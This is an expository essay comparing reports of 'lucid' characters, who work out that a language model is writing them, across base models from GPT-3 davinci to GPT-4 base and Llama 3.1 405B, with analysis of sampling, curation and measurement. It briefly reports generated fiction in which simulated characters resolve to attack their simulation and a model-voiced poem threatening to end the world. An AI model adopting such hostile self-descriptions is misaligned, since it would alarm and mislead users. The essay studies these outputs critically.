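# Lucid characters in base models: reports compared from GPT-3 davinci to GPT-4 base and Llama 3.1 405B

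## Base models, their characters and the models compared

Characters in machine-generated fiction sometimes conclude that they live in a simulation, that somebody is writing them, or that a language model is producing every word they speak. A character who does so is called lucid, like a dreamer who realises they are dreaming. The people who report such characters mostly work with base models, which are language models trained only to predict how text continues, without the further training that turns them into assistants like ChatGPT.

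The reports begin with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and continue through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to later open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A few devoted users have firm impressions of whether lucid characters appear more readily, make more sense and last longer as models grow more capable, but hardly anyone has counts.

*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a 2022 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is an early account. It describes how janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the alignment company Conjecture, prompted GPT-3 as a hobby to write stories whose characters slowly realise that some sort of fiction engine is writing them. The characters sometimes guess rather well what kind of engine it is. Janus also built the best-known tool for this kind of writing and popularised much of its vocabulary, so one person has influenced much of the evidence.

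### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers to lower −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This quantity is zero when p is 1 and large when p is 1 in 1,000. Training favors truth, usefulness and a steady character only where they make the next token easier to predict.

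To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's raw score for the token and T is the temperature, so a temperature below 1 raises the chance of the likeliest tokens and a temperature above 1 raises the chance of unlikely ones. People who write fiction with base models tend to stay between 0.5 and a little over 1, because low temperatures cause repetition and temperatures above about 1.5 usually produce gibberish. Because each token is drawn at random, the same text can have many different continuations, which users call branches.

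The loop treats a human's prompt and the model's own earlier output alike, as the text so far. Once a mistake is sampled, it becomes evidence about what kind of document the text is. Alexander's example is a Victorian story in which a character takes out her cell phone. Lines like this are rare in ordinary Victorian novels but common in dream sequences, time-travel stories and stories about simulated worlds.

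Invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that before the phone appears, the text looks 98% likely to be a realist novel and 2% likely to be a story about a dream or simulation. Suppose also that a phone turns up at such a point in 1 realist novel in 100,000 and 1 dream story in 100. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the phone appears are 0.02 × 0.01 to 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 20 to 1 in favour of the dream story. Nobody programs this calculation into the model, but a good predictor has to approximate its result, so in the most likely next lines somebody now remarks that the world makes no sense. Alexander calls each step "predictable and non-spooky", though he finds the end result weird. Anomalies like this, which include errors, repetitions and contradictions, come up in nearly every account of lucid characters.

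The procedure doesn't give the model a character of its own. In a later post, from January 2023, Astral Codex Ten explains this through janus's comparison with physics. Physics has no aims but determines how events unfold, and a base model similarly determines how texts unfold under the conventions of language and genre. Given the opening of a romance, it continues as a romance novelist would. Given a line by Darth Vader, it continues as Vader. Given only the command to write a poem about trees, it may well fail, because in the training text such a line can begin many things besides a poem.

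Alexander also retells the story of a user who asked a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The model was the same both times, but the second prompt made a smarter speaker more likely.

Janus uses "simulacrum" for a person or thing that the model portrays, as do many posts. "Character" is plainer and covers narrators as well as people in a story.

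### What post-training changes

In *davinci-002*, its description of one of its base models, OpenAI says such models are "not trained with instruction following". In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions by training it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback), until one manner of speaking dominates. According to Alexander, ChatGPT is still a simulator after this training but has settled on one character, the helpful and honest assistant, and it would claim to be Darth Vader if the raters had rewarded it for that.

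This comparison is limited to base models because a chat assistant that calls itself a language model is repeating what its developer trained it to say, which is little evidence of what it could have worked out. A base model has had no such training, so when one of its characters talks about being generated, the statement comes from the preceding text and from whatever the training data made likely.

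Post-training also narrows the range of what a model writes. Alexander describes a test in which janus asked an older GPT-3 and a newer, instruction-trained version, both at the same temperature, to pick a random number. The older model often failed to give a sensible answer, but its answers varied, while the newer one almost always chose 63. A model like the newer one is of little use to a writer who wants to see ten different things happen to the same character, and users who look for lucid characters have mostly preferred base models for the same reason.

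### Four degrees of lucidity

People who post about lucid characters have no shared scale for lucidity, and they often use "situational awareness" to mean anything from a vague unease to a technical description. Their reports can be sorted into four degrees. The examples are invented, and all concern a lighthouse keeper whose staircase keeps changing length.

1. The character suspects a dream or a simulation. "I have counted these stairs twice tonight and got two numbers. I think I must be asleep."
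2. The character says that it, or its world, is text. "There is no staircase. There is a sentence about a staircase, and I stop where it stops."
3. The character names a language model as the source. "A language model is writing me. It wrote the stairs as well, and it lost count."
4. The character describes the process correctly. "Something takes in all the words so far, gives odds to every word that could follow, draws one and begins again. It keeps no count of the stairs anywhere except on this page."

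A character who says that an artificial intelligence is running the world as a simulation is only at degree 1, because that is the plot of well-known films and requires no idea of text. A character in a novel who addresses the author is at degree 2, and characters in human novels have done this for centuries. To reach degree 3, a character must name a machine that produces language or describe one unmistakably.

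An impressive passage can rate lower under strict scoring. Alexander's main example is a story janus generated as an extra chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan novel. In it, Professor Quirrell lectures Harry on a magic that lets a book hold a collection of narrative branches at once. He describes spirits that Tom Riddle created, which are self-aware only on the pages of his diary, and warns that anyone who studies the subject begins to see that part of himself has dreamed the universe into existence. Harry guesses that whoever types on the magical paper creates a universe as he reads. Alexander says the story is the closest he has seen to characters working out that they are inside GPT-3.

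The imagery fits a language model very well, but Quirrell applies it to Riddle's spirits. In the passage Alexander quotes, neither Quirrell nor Harry says that he himself is made of words. Quirrell's talk of dreaming reaches degree 1, and any further lucidity is the reader's inference.

### Three situations that reports mix

The same sentence about being generated means different things depending on who utters it and what the prompt has already given away.

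In the classic case, a character in a story grows suspicious. The Victorian woman with the phone is an example, if the prompt was an ordinary Victorian opening with no hint of simulations. Her picture of her situation is false at first and becomes more accurate as the story goes on.

A narrator who speaks as the model is different from a character who becomes lucid. Alexander gives an example in which janus tried to have GPT-3 write documentation for a writing tool. The output began repeating the word "and" on every line, then broke off to announce an essay on how to use GPT-2, "a large probability language model". Alexander attributes this to GPT-3's training data, which included discussions of GPT-2 that showed its habit of looping, so the likeliest continuation after a loop is sometimes a remark about language models. Naming a language model would be degree 3, but here the document has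 changed genre and no character in a story has discovered anything. The remark also names the wrong model, since a GPT-3 model produced it.

In the remaining case, the prompt states what the speaker is. The clearest instance is Kanad Chakrabarti's *Situational awareness example* (2023), which opens a dialogue between Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot constructors of Stanisław Lem's *Cyberiad*, by having Trurl declare that the charade is over and that the two of them are simulated. Chakrabarti wanted to know whether characters who knew the truth would draw conclusions from it. On one branch, they resolved to attack the simulation. Such a run can show how well and for how long a character reasons about its condition, but not how readily characters come to suspect it without being told. The same is true of prompts that ask for a poem by an AI about its feelings or set up an interview with a language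 model.

Chakrabarti's other main prompt shows that there is no sharp boundary between the cases. In it, two characters from Vernor Vinge's science fiction discuss a lawsuit that future beings have brought against the people of the 2020s who designed an AI that ended all life on Earth. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the speakers are simulated. On one branch, they worked out that they were and argued about what reasons the AI simulating them might have. The idea of simulation was new, but the prompt had already introduced a powerful AI. Chakrabarti calls it trivial to trigger the realisation by mentioning simulation or a film such as *The Matrix*, and he found it relatively easy with characters from niche fiction.

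A fair score counts only what the generated text adds to the prompt. The prompt already puts Trurl at degree 1, so only degree 2 or above would count for him.

### Loom and curation

Most of the published stories come from Loom, the tool that janus built for writing with GPT-3. Loom generates several continuations of the same text and displays them as a tree. The user chooses which one to extend, and can go back to an earlier fork or begin a new branch halfway through a paragraph. A user may ask for five or ten continuations near the start, where variety is more useful, and two or three further in. This choosing, called curation, influences the story even if the user types nothing, because the model continues from the chosen text. A user who keeps picking the eerier of two branches will soon have an eerie story. Alexander describes the Harry Potter chapter as a "rigged demo" because janus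 generated for a long time and picked a favourite, and Alexander then selected the best parts of it to quote. Curated stories can show what a model is capable of writing, but not how often it writes that way. Measuring that requires uncurated runs, which sample from a prompt with nobody choosing among the branches.

### Readiness, coherence and duration

"More lucid" can mean at least three things, and a model may gain on one while losing on another.

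Readiness is how easily lucidity appears. Its proper measure is the rate of lucidity, which is the share of uncurated runs of a fixed length, from a fixed prompt, in which a character reaches a stated degree. If 3 runs in 100 produce a character who suspects a dream, the rate at degree 1 is 3% for that prompt and length. Length matters because longer runs give characters more chances to turn lucid. If a model's characters have a constant 1% chance of turning lucid in every 100 tokens, the rate is about 10% over 1,000 tokens and about 55% over 8,000. The prompt matters as much, since an opening full of robots and an opening set in a bakery will give different rates. Temperature also changes the rate, because it affects how many anomalies the text contains. Few users have counted in this way. When they write that something happens "often" or "quickly", they are usually recalling sessions with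 prompts they wrote themselves.

A character's statements about its condition are coherent if they fit with each other and with the story, and accurate if they are true. Either quality can easily occur without the other. A character who gives a lucid, well-argued account of being a brain in a vat is coherent and wrong, while the sentence about GPT-2 that followed a string of "and"s was nearly right about its source but belonged to no coherent train of thought. Only degree 4 requires accuracy about the mechanism. At degree 1, accuracy is easy to achieve, because a character who says "this is a simulation" is roughly right, in janus's sense of the word, whatever made the character say it.

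Duration is how long the awareness lasts, measured in tokens or scenes from the first lucid statement to the point where the character drops the matter or behaves as if it had never come up. Chakrabarti complained that characters in his sessions would mention being in a simulation and then carry on without pursuing the thought, which is a finding about duration but not about readiness.

Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits how long a character can stay lucid. Once the character's moment of realisation falls outside the context, it can no longer affect what the character says unless later text repeats it. The models that people compare differ in context length by a factor of more than sixty.

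### The four models

OpenAI launched GPT-3 as four models named ada, babbage, curie and davinci, with davinci the largest. Customers could use it through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and many first used it through the text game AI Dungeon. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, davinci went offline on 4 January 2024.

OpenAI offered code-davinci-002 as part of Codex, a line of models for programmers, in a free beta with tight usage limits. On 20 March 2023 the company gave notice that Codex would end on 23 March. In the email, which a user copied into the OpenAI forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI gave as its reason that the newer GPT-3.5 models were good enough at coding. It recommended GPT-3.5-Turbo as a replacement, but that was a chat model, so it was of no use to anyone who had valued code-davinci-002 for being untuned.

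The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) pointed out that scientists could no longer reproduce work done with Codex, because nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the model. An OpenAI spokesman replied that Codex had always been a limited beta. After the protests, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep supporting it for researchers, but a user in the forum thread said no one knew who counted as a researcher.

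The model stayed in service for a while after its supposed end in March 2023. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June 2023. OpenAI then scheduled the model for shutdown on 4 January 2024, along with davinci. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers of Microsoft's cloud who had set it up before 6 July 2023 could keep it until 14 June 2024. For most people, though, free experiment ended in March 2023, and later reports come from a much smaller group.

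OpenAI never put the base version of GPT-4 on general sale. It offered the model, through an application form, to a limited number of researchers studying alignment or the risks and effects of AI. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone who owned or could rent the hardware could run the base model privately for as long as they liked.

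The figures in the table vary in quality. OpenAI described davinci in its paper on GPT-3. It left GPT-4's size out of its technical report, but the research organisation Epoch AI has published an estimate of the computing used to train the model. Meta documented Llama 3.1 in a long paper and a model card. For code-davinci-002, there is little beyond OpenAI's model listing from the time and users' recollections.

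| | davinci | code-davinci-002 | GPT-4 base | Llama 3.1 405B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2020, GPT-3 paper; API beta from June 2020 | 2022, an estimate: users were writing with it by that summer | No public release; OpenAI announced the chat version on 14 March 2023 | 23 July 2024, Meta |
| Size or compute | 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ operations, GPT-3 paper | Unpublished | Size unpublished; about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI's estimate | 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, Meta's paper |
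| Training cut-off | October 2019, OpenAI's model listing | June 2021, OpenAI's model listing | September 2021, GPT-4 technical report | December 2023, Meta's model card |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens, GPT-3 paper | About 8,000 tokens, a user in *Who is still using Codex?* | 8,192 tokens, an estimate: OpenAI's figure for the standard chat version | 128,000 tokens, Meta's model card |
| Who could use it | API customers until 4 January 2024, OpenAI | Users of a free beta until 23 March 2023, then researchers, The Decoder | Selected researchers, OpenAI's application form | Anyone who accepts Meta's licence |

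If Epoch AI's estimate is right, training compute grew nearly seventyfold from davinci to GPT-4 but less than doubled from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B. Between those last two models, the training text changed more than the compute did. A model's training data contains almost nothing from after its cut-off date, which limits what a character could know about its own origin. Davinci's data ended after the release of GPT-2 and before the announcement of GPT-3, so a davinci character could name a language model but never the one producing it. GPT-4's data largely stopped more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Llama's data covered the whole first year of public argument about chatbots, including published examples of lucid characters, and the effect of that text on its own characters is hard to separate from any gain in capability.

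### Models that share a name

OpenAI used the name "davinci" for both base models and models trained to follow instructions. When it announced their retirement in July 2023, it listed davinci and code-davinci-002 as base models, and text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under InstructGPT, its name for the instruction-trained line. A lucid character from text-davinci-003 is therefore not evidence about base models. There is also a base model called davinci-002, without the prefix, but OpenAI made it to replace davinci and curie, with a training cut-off of September 2021, so results from it are not evidence about the davinci of 2020. OpenAI set its shutdown for 28 September 2026, but a later list of coming shutdowns no longer includes it.

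Model names in older posts can mislead in two other ways. People used code-davinci-002 for fiction, poetry and philosophical dialogue, and OpenAI listed it among the base GPT models, although its name suggests that it can only program and The Decoder described Codex as a specialist trained mostly on public code. The label "GPT-3.5" became public only in late 2022, when OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. Before that, someone who wrote "GPT-3" could have been using davinci, an instruction-trained model, or code-davinci-002.

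"GPT-4" is the most misleading model name, because most people who use it mean the chat model. Chakrabarti's notes announce sessions with code-davinci-002, a base model, and GPT-4, but a footnote explains that as of April 2023 most outside researchers could reach GPT-4 only in its tuned form, through ChatGPT. In one session, he had code-davinci-002 write several continuations for Trurl and Klapaucius, picked one that showed a hint of agency, and pasted it into ChatGPT with some prompts of his own to get the characters planning. Any planning therefore came from a post-trained assistant continuing a base model's story at his request. Unless an author writes "base" or had documented access to the base model, it is safest to assume that "GPT-4" means the assistant.

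## How readily lucid characters appear

Determining whether lucid characters appear more readily in one model than in another requires measuring each model's rate of lucidity. This rate is k/N, where N is the number of uncurated runs and k is the number in which a character reaches at least the stated degree of lucidity within L tokens. Runs that break off early still count toward N, because excluding them would inflate the rate for a model whose texts often stop short.

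Small samples give poor estimates of how often lucid characters appear. If 3 of 100 runs are lucid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 8%. Telling a model with a 3% rate from one with a 6% rate takes roughly 750 runs of each at the usual statistical standards, and someone has to judge all 1,500 texts.

Users more often talk about how quickly characters turn lucid than about the rate. If the chance of turning lucid is the same at every token, h, then the rate over L tokens is 1 − (1 − h)^L, and half of all runs have turned lucid after about 0.69/h tokens. That is about 6,900 tokens if h is 1 in 10,000, and about 3,500 if h is twice as high. A model whose characters turn lucid faster therefore has a higher rate at any length, provided that nobody is steering the text.

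No user report on davinci, code-davinci-002 or GPT-4 base gives a rate, or even the number of runs the writer looked at.

In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts from the forum LessWrong, janus mentions that many users of base models had noticed "this phenomenon" and that janus's group of trainees in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, was trying to measure it, but gives no figures. Judging by the replies, the phenomenon was base models producing text presented as a language model's own. One reader, cfoster0, wanted to see it happen reproducibly and "without forcing".

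Another reader, Phil Bland, objected that training should penalise any text that claims to be a language model's output unless the training data contains such claims. This is a good reason to expect few such claims in the middle of an ordinary, well-made document, but a weaker one once the text has gone wrong. Training grades a model only on its predictions of other people's text, never on text it generated itself, so a page with a machine's characteristic mistakes may resemble little that the model has trained on. The training data also does contain such claims, in published samples of earlier models' output.

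### GPT-3: mistakes and repetitions

Janus told Scott Alexander that GPT-3's characters grow suspicious most often after the model makes a mistake. In the example of the Victorian woman with a cell phone, her suspicion develops in several steps, any of which can fail.

A weak model easily loses track of its setting and may write a phone into a scene where it doesn't belong. It can't go back and delete the phone. Astral Codex Ten describes the model as then inferring why a human would have put it there. The author might have been careless, but authors and editors catch most mistakes that large, so the phone is often more likely to be deliberate. That makes a dream story more likely, in which somebody soon remarks on the oddity.

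If the woman then wonders aloud whether she is dreaming, her question is further evidence that this is a story about dreams, and the next speaker is more likely to take it up. This would explain the characters Alexander describes, who become aware gradually. The process stops if the model treats the phone as a simple mistake and carries on, or if another character changes the subject before the idea is established.

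Small oddities can add up to the same result. Chakrabarti, who worked with code-davinci-002, describes characters who remark on the weirdness accumulated in the text and suddenly ask whether they are in a simulation. If a certain kind of small inconsistency is twice as likely in a dream story as in a realist one, ten independent inconsistencies multiply the odds of a dream story by 2^10, or about 1,000, the same factor as in the earlier phone example, whose figures were also invented. Chakrabarti found lucidity sometimes easy to stumble into but not always easy to bring about on purpose. He calls his observations "weak hunches" and credits janus with the idea that inconsistencies trigger lucidity, so his agreement on that point isn't wholly independent.

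Repetition leads to lucidity in a different way, and to a higher degree of it. A sentence that has occurred twice in a row is more likely to occur a third time, because text that repeats itself, such as a chorus or a computer log, usually keeps doing so. Each repetition makes the next more likely, until random sampling happens to produce something else. The model then has to predict what follows, say, twenty copies of the same sentence, and sometimes it predicts a remark about language models, like the one about GPT-2 that ended the string of "and"s. Alexander considers this the most common way for GPT-3 to correctly identify what it is.

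The phone leads characters only to degree 1. The loop skips the suspicion and leads to degree 3, though usually in the words of a commentator rather than a character. A tester who counted commentators as well as characters would therefore find a higher rate of lucidity in GPT-3 than one who counted only characters. The difference would depend on how often the model got stuck in a loop, which varies with temperature.

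Janus states that suspicion comes "most often" after a mistake, but not how often a mistake leads to a lucid scene. GPT-3 made many mistakes, and most of them may have passed without comment. If a model makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 tokens, scattered at random, about 95% of 300-token passages contain at least one, so nearly every lucid scene would follow a mistake even if mistakes did nothing to cause it. Mistakes probably do contribute, because the mechanism is plausible, but showing this would require comparing runs that contain an anomaly with runs from the same prompt that don't.

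Alexander's post also includes no transcript of the Victorian scene or of any other story in which a character notices a mistake and concludes that they are in a simulation. Its long example, the Harry Potter chapter, doesn't start from a mistake in the story. The evidence that anomalies trigger lucidity in GPT-3 is therefore janus's summary of many private sessions and an explanation that fits how the model works.

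### GPT-4 base: "even faster"

In late 2023, someone on LessWrong asked what the base version of GPT-4 was like. Janus, who had access to it, replied with impressions, most of them from messages on Discord. OpenAI had not yet given permission to share the model's output, so the reply described the text without showing any.

According to this reply, text that janus writes in Loom tends to start describing itself, and even Loom, although nobody introduces either idea except through the choice of branches. This usually happens quickly, "even faster" with GPT-4 base than with earlier models, and faster when the text is coherent. Janus adds that this doesn't require deliberately searching for self-aware text, but that branches that look interesting and consistent often develop into it. It is therefore unclear how much of the speed comes from the model and how much from the person choosing the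 branches.

The reply also describes janus's first substantial session with the model, which had a different result. The text contained indirect allusions but nothing extremely overt, such as the model speaking as itself. The material for the session included a description of GPT models in an imitation of janus's voice, which ought to have made an open statement more likely. Janus thinks the choice of branches probably worked against it. Janus was choosing branches to follow a planned outline, and was "pretty sure" that some of the others would have quickly led to overt self-awareness.

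That may well be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because awareness that appears under curation counts as a sign of the model's readiness, while its absence is attributed to the curation. janus could have separated the two explanations simply by letting the program continue from the same opening without choosing among its outputs.

Janus also had uneven experience with the two models, having used GPT-3 since 2020 but mentioning only two occasions of deep, open-ended use of GPT-4 base. At each fork, janus generated four continuations of 100 tokens, and often started a new branch from the middle of one. "Faster" could therefore refer to tokens in the finished text, the number of forks or the time spent. GPT-4 base also wrote better continuations, which gave janus more branches worth following, so a session might reach self-description after fewer forks even if GPT-4 base were no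 more inclined to describe itself than GPT-3.

Still, this is a direct comparison by someone who had spent more time with these models than almost anyone, and the newer model clearly reached self-describing text sooner. It's weak evidence for a higher rate of lucidity, because a person was guiding the text. Self-describing text may also be an essay or a narrator's reflection, with no character in it.

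### Mistakes as trigger, coherence as accelerator

The two accounts seem to conflict. With GPT-3, characters became suspicious because the text went wrong, so a model that went wrong more often should have produced more suspicious characters. With GPT-4 base, the text began to describe itself sooner when it was coherent.

These accounts may describe different routes to lucidity. In a story, mistakes in the text give a character something to be puzzled about. An essay about writing, memory or branching paths can come to discuss its own composition without any mistake, and it gets there sooner if it is coherent, because each paragraph builds on the last. Loom may favour the second route, since a person choosing among four versions of the next paragraph is likely to discard one with a blunder in it.

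Coherence can also make a mistake more informative, because an anomaly is evidence of a strange story only if the rest of the text makes carelessness unlikely. In the Victorian example, the text might be a careful realist novel, a dream story or, as a third possibility, the work of a careless writer. Suppose the phone turns up at a given point in 1 careful novel in 100,000, 1 dream story in 100 and 1 careless text in 200.

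If the page has been flawless so far, the probabilities before the phone appears might be 97.9% for a careful novel, 2% for a dream story and 0.1% for a careless text. Multiplying each by its chance of containing the phone, then rescaling to total 100%, puts the dream story at about 93%. If the page is already full of slips, the probabilities might instead be 98% for a careless text and 2% for a dream story. The phone then raises the dream story only to about 4%, because a careless writer could easily make another mistake. A single mistake on an otherwise clean page is far more likely to make a character lucid than the tenth mistake on a messy one. Oddities can gradually lead to lucidity only while they look deliberate.

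On this view, lucid characters are most likely to appear in text that is nearly always coherent but occasionally isn't, which describes GPT-4 base's output better than davinci's. But the figures are invented, and janus's other remarks about GPT-4 base don't fit this view neatly.

Janus writes that the model is less tolerant of flaws than its predecessors. If a prompt contains a defect that the story doesn't explain, the text tends to break down in some way. Janus found it fairly common for the model to scold the user for letting it generate such gibberish, and then end the text. (A model can end a text by producing a special end-of-document token.) According to janus, earlier base models also showed this kind of awareness but were more tolerant of flaws.

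Another user, whom janus quotes, says the older code-davinci-002 would gloss over flaws in a text and, if they became too obvious, work them into a more surreal story, while GPT-4 base did neither. A suspicious character would normally appear in that surreal story. If GPT-4 base instead responds to a flaw by leaving the story and criticizing the text, it has detected the mistake without producing a lucid character.

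The scolding is hard to score because a voice that complains about generated gibberish has reached at least degree 2, and perhaps degree 3, but belongs to a narrator or commentator who speaks after the story has collapsed. GPT-4 base could easily have a higher rate than code-davinci-002 if a tester counts such voices, and a lower one if the tester counts only people in the story.

### Fewer errors, more notice

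Model improvement can affect the anomaly route in two opposing ways. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so its characters have less to remark on. It also follows the text more closely, so its characters may remark on a larger share of the mistakes that remain. The number of remarks per 1,000 tokens is the number of anomalies per 1,000 tokens multiplied by the share that characters remark on, so it could rise or fall.

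The table compares three invented models, each stronger than the one before. Its last two columns assume that remarks occur randomly and independently, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of remarks.

| Invented model | Anomalies per 1,000 tokens | Share that draw a remark | Remarks per 1,000 tokens | Runs of 1,000 tokens with a remark | Runs of 8,000 tokens with a remark |
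|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| Middling | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 18% | 80% |
| Strong | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 33% |

From the weak model to the middling one, mistakes become five times rarer, but characters remark on a share of them ten times larger, so the remarks double. From the middling model to the strong one, mistakes become four times rarer and the share stays the same, so the remarks fall to a quarter. A user would therefore see lucidity rise with capability when comparing only the first two models, and fall when comparing only the last two.

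The reports on GPT-4 base suggest that it made fewer errors than earlier base models but was less tolerant of flaws. janus often found technically correct and insightful material in all four continuations, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 base models had produced a lot of nonsense on technical subjects. The remaining mistakes looked more like typos or factual slips than confusion. A reply on LessWrong suggested that GPT-4 base was less tolerant of flaws because a model with more and better training data would have stronger expectations about any text and would draw conclusions from nuances the user never intended.

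One measurement is relevant to this second point, although it concerns authorship, not lucidity. Janus gave GPT-4 base the text of a LessWrong comment followed by the words "comment by" and checked the next-token probabilities. For a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, the model put about 92% on Gwern. For one by the researcher Beth Barnes, it put about 6% on her. Barnes's name was about 1,100 times as likely after her own comment as after Gwern's, and Gwern's name was about 35 times as likely after Gwern's own comment as after hers. With davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cut-off, each name was only about four times as likely after that person's comment as after the other's.

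This test covered only two comments, and the commenter Jacob Pfau pointed out that Gwern is an easy case because he has written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. Still, it shows a stronger base model inferring much more about where the same text came from. Janus expects the same ability to work on the model's own output, so that clues in generated text would point to a machine as its author. If so, as models improve, anomalies should disappear more slowly than blunders. A page without blunders such as misplaced phones can still have an unnaturally even style or keep reusing the same names, and a strong enough model could treat these as evidence too.

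Without such subtler clues, lucidity prompted by anomalies must eventually become rare, because the share of mistakes that characters remark on can't exceed 100%, while the number of mistakes can keep falling. At 0.05 anomalies per 1,000 tokens, a model whose characters remarked on every one would only match the strong model in the table.

The calculation also needs a third factor, the share of remarks on anomalies that come from lucid characters. Suppose half of the weak model's remarks come from characters who suspect a dream, and the rest are jokes or quick corrections. In the middling model, suppose only a quarter do, and the rest are scoldings that end the text. Both models then produce 0.05 lucid characters per 1,000 tokens, although the middling one reacts to anomalies twice as often. The way base models work doesn't determine any of the three factors, so the direction of the trend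 has to come from observation.

A tester could measure separately how often each model makes mistakes and how its characters react to them. The first test would sample ordinary stories from each model and count the mistakes. The second would put the same cell phone into the same clean Victorian page, have each model continue it several hundred times, and sort the results into characters who suspect something, voices that complain about the text, and no reaction at all. Anyone with the hardware can still run both tests on Llama 3.1 405B, and the researchers to whom OpenAI gave access could have run them on GPT-4 base. OpenAI has withdrawn davinci and code-davinci-002, so informal reports are likely to remain the main evidence for those earlier models.

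## How coherent and accurate the characters are

When users call a newer model's characters "more coherent", they may mean three different things. The prose may be more fluent, with grammatical sentences in the right style. A character's thinking may be more consistent, so that what she says on the third page follows from what she said on the first. Or she may explain more accurately how the text is produced.

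Curation helps with fluency, coherence and accuracy, though not equally. Any reader can reject a clumsy sentence, and most notice a contradiction, but the user has to know how a language model works to reject a wrong account of one. Janus knows this very well, so a passage from one of janus's sessions may be accurate partly because janus selected it.

### GPT-3: Quirrell's lecture on magical books

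The best-known example for GPT-3 is the Harry Potter chapter in which Professor Quirrell explains "Dittomancy", the making of books that hold many possible stories. The chapter is not firm evidence about davinci, because it is unclear which engine wrote it. Alexander says only "GPT-3" in his Astral Codex Ten post, and that name could mean any of several models by 20 September 2022, when the SSC Podcast released the post as audio.

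Quirrell's lecture describes a language model accurately in several ways. The many branches in his books resemble the probabilities a model gives to every continuation, and the spirits in Riddle's diary exist only on its pages, like any character in generated text. Quirrell tells Harry that his thoughts keep creating facts, and that these will form a self-consistent history one way or another. Similarly, each token a model samples becomes a fact that affects everything it writes afterward.

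The closest match is on a slide in Quirrell's presentation that begins to type itself. It describes a "nonsense machine" that tells a story in which an event happens before its cause, and history then rearranges itself to supply one. A base model does the same when it puts a phone in a Victorian drawing room and only afterwards explains it as part of a dream.

The lecture never mentions that the machine learned from existing text or that it writes one small piece at a time, the two facts a textbook would begin with. The metaphor is so loose that Quirrell could almost as well be describing the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics or a choose-your-own-adventure book. Alexander's readers already knew that GPT-3 had written the chapter, and one commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared it to an ink blot test.

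Other readers raised more specific objections. One pointed out that Harry's supposed insight only repeats what Quirrell has just told him, so the chapter contains a simulated character who describes a method of simulation without knowing that he is simulated. Another quoted five paragraph endings that hint at something profound and leave the reader to work out what it is. A third traced the word "Dittomancy" to the fantasy series *Erfworld*, where it means the magical copying of things and people. The same reader found misused words and inconsistent thoughts that suggested no underlying point. A fourth thought the sentence in which Harry's mind looks up at the stars "with a sense of agony" was a failed metaphor of a kind GPT-3 often produced.

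These objections are much more about the line of thought than the prose, which several readers thought a human had written. The chapter is fluent and vivid, but its argument drifts, and its claims are accurate only if the reader reinterprets them.

### code-davinci-002: poems by a named machine

*I Am Code* (2023) is a book of poems that its editors credit to code-davinci-002. The editors are Brent Katz, a journalist and podcast producer; Simon Rich, a humorist and screenwriter; and Josh Morgenthau, who runs his family's farm. Their friend Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, introduced them to the technology.

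They began with imitations. In a *New Yorker* article that Althouse (2022) quotes on her blog, Rich recalls requesting poems in the style of one poet after another, then an introduction by Mark Twain and a "cautionary epilogue" by George Orwell. The three later asked for poems in the computer's own voice. According to publisher Hachette Book Group's author page, *code-davinci-002*, they almost always set the temperature to 0.7 and the maximum length to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

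The editors say they chose among the model's poems but changed none of its words. They told the model which poems they liked best and asked for more like them, and after a while they gave no other guidance. Because their favourites became part of the prompt, an editor who liked despairing poems would get more of them.

The result was mostly grim. One poem, written in response to a request about how the model feels about humans, has a speaker whose makers have forgotten it. The poem repeats "my creator is dead" again and again and ends in a column of "HELP ME". This reads as panic, but the desperate effect may come from a loop, since repetition is the most common failure of a base model and a temperature of 0.7 encourages it. If the model can only repeat the line or stop, and repeating is 20 times as likely at temperature 1, then at 0.7 it is 20^(1/0.7), or about 72, times as likely.

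The editors wondered whether they had created the gloom themselves. They consulted Blake Lemoine, the former Google engineer who had claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and he suggested that the poet was one of many voices in the model. The editors thought that if they had fed the most cheerful poems back in, a different voice might have written a different book, though they suspected that this voice would have been harder to bring out.

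Their evidence is a test on what they call an "untrained" code-davinci-002, apparently one without their chosen poems in the prompt. They asked for a cheerful, upbeat poem by code-davinci-002 about how it feels about humans. The speaker declared itself God, claimed to have made everyone, threatened to end the world, and then repeated "I am the God" over and over. One poem, which the editors picked to make a point, can't show that the model tends to write this way. But Gwern, who had been collecting GPT-3 poetry since 2020, also found that davinci models were prone to eerie poems about AI, so the eeriness probably doesn't come only from the editors' taste.

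The poems provide very little evidence about whether characters can work out what they are, because a prompt that names a machine as the poet already puts the speaker at degree 3. Only a correct account of the process, at degree 4, would be further evidence, and neither of the two poems described here contains one. The speaker of the first is wrong about its makers, who were still running it, and the speaker of the second reverses the relation between humans and machines.

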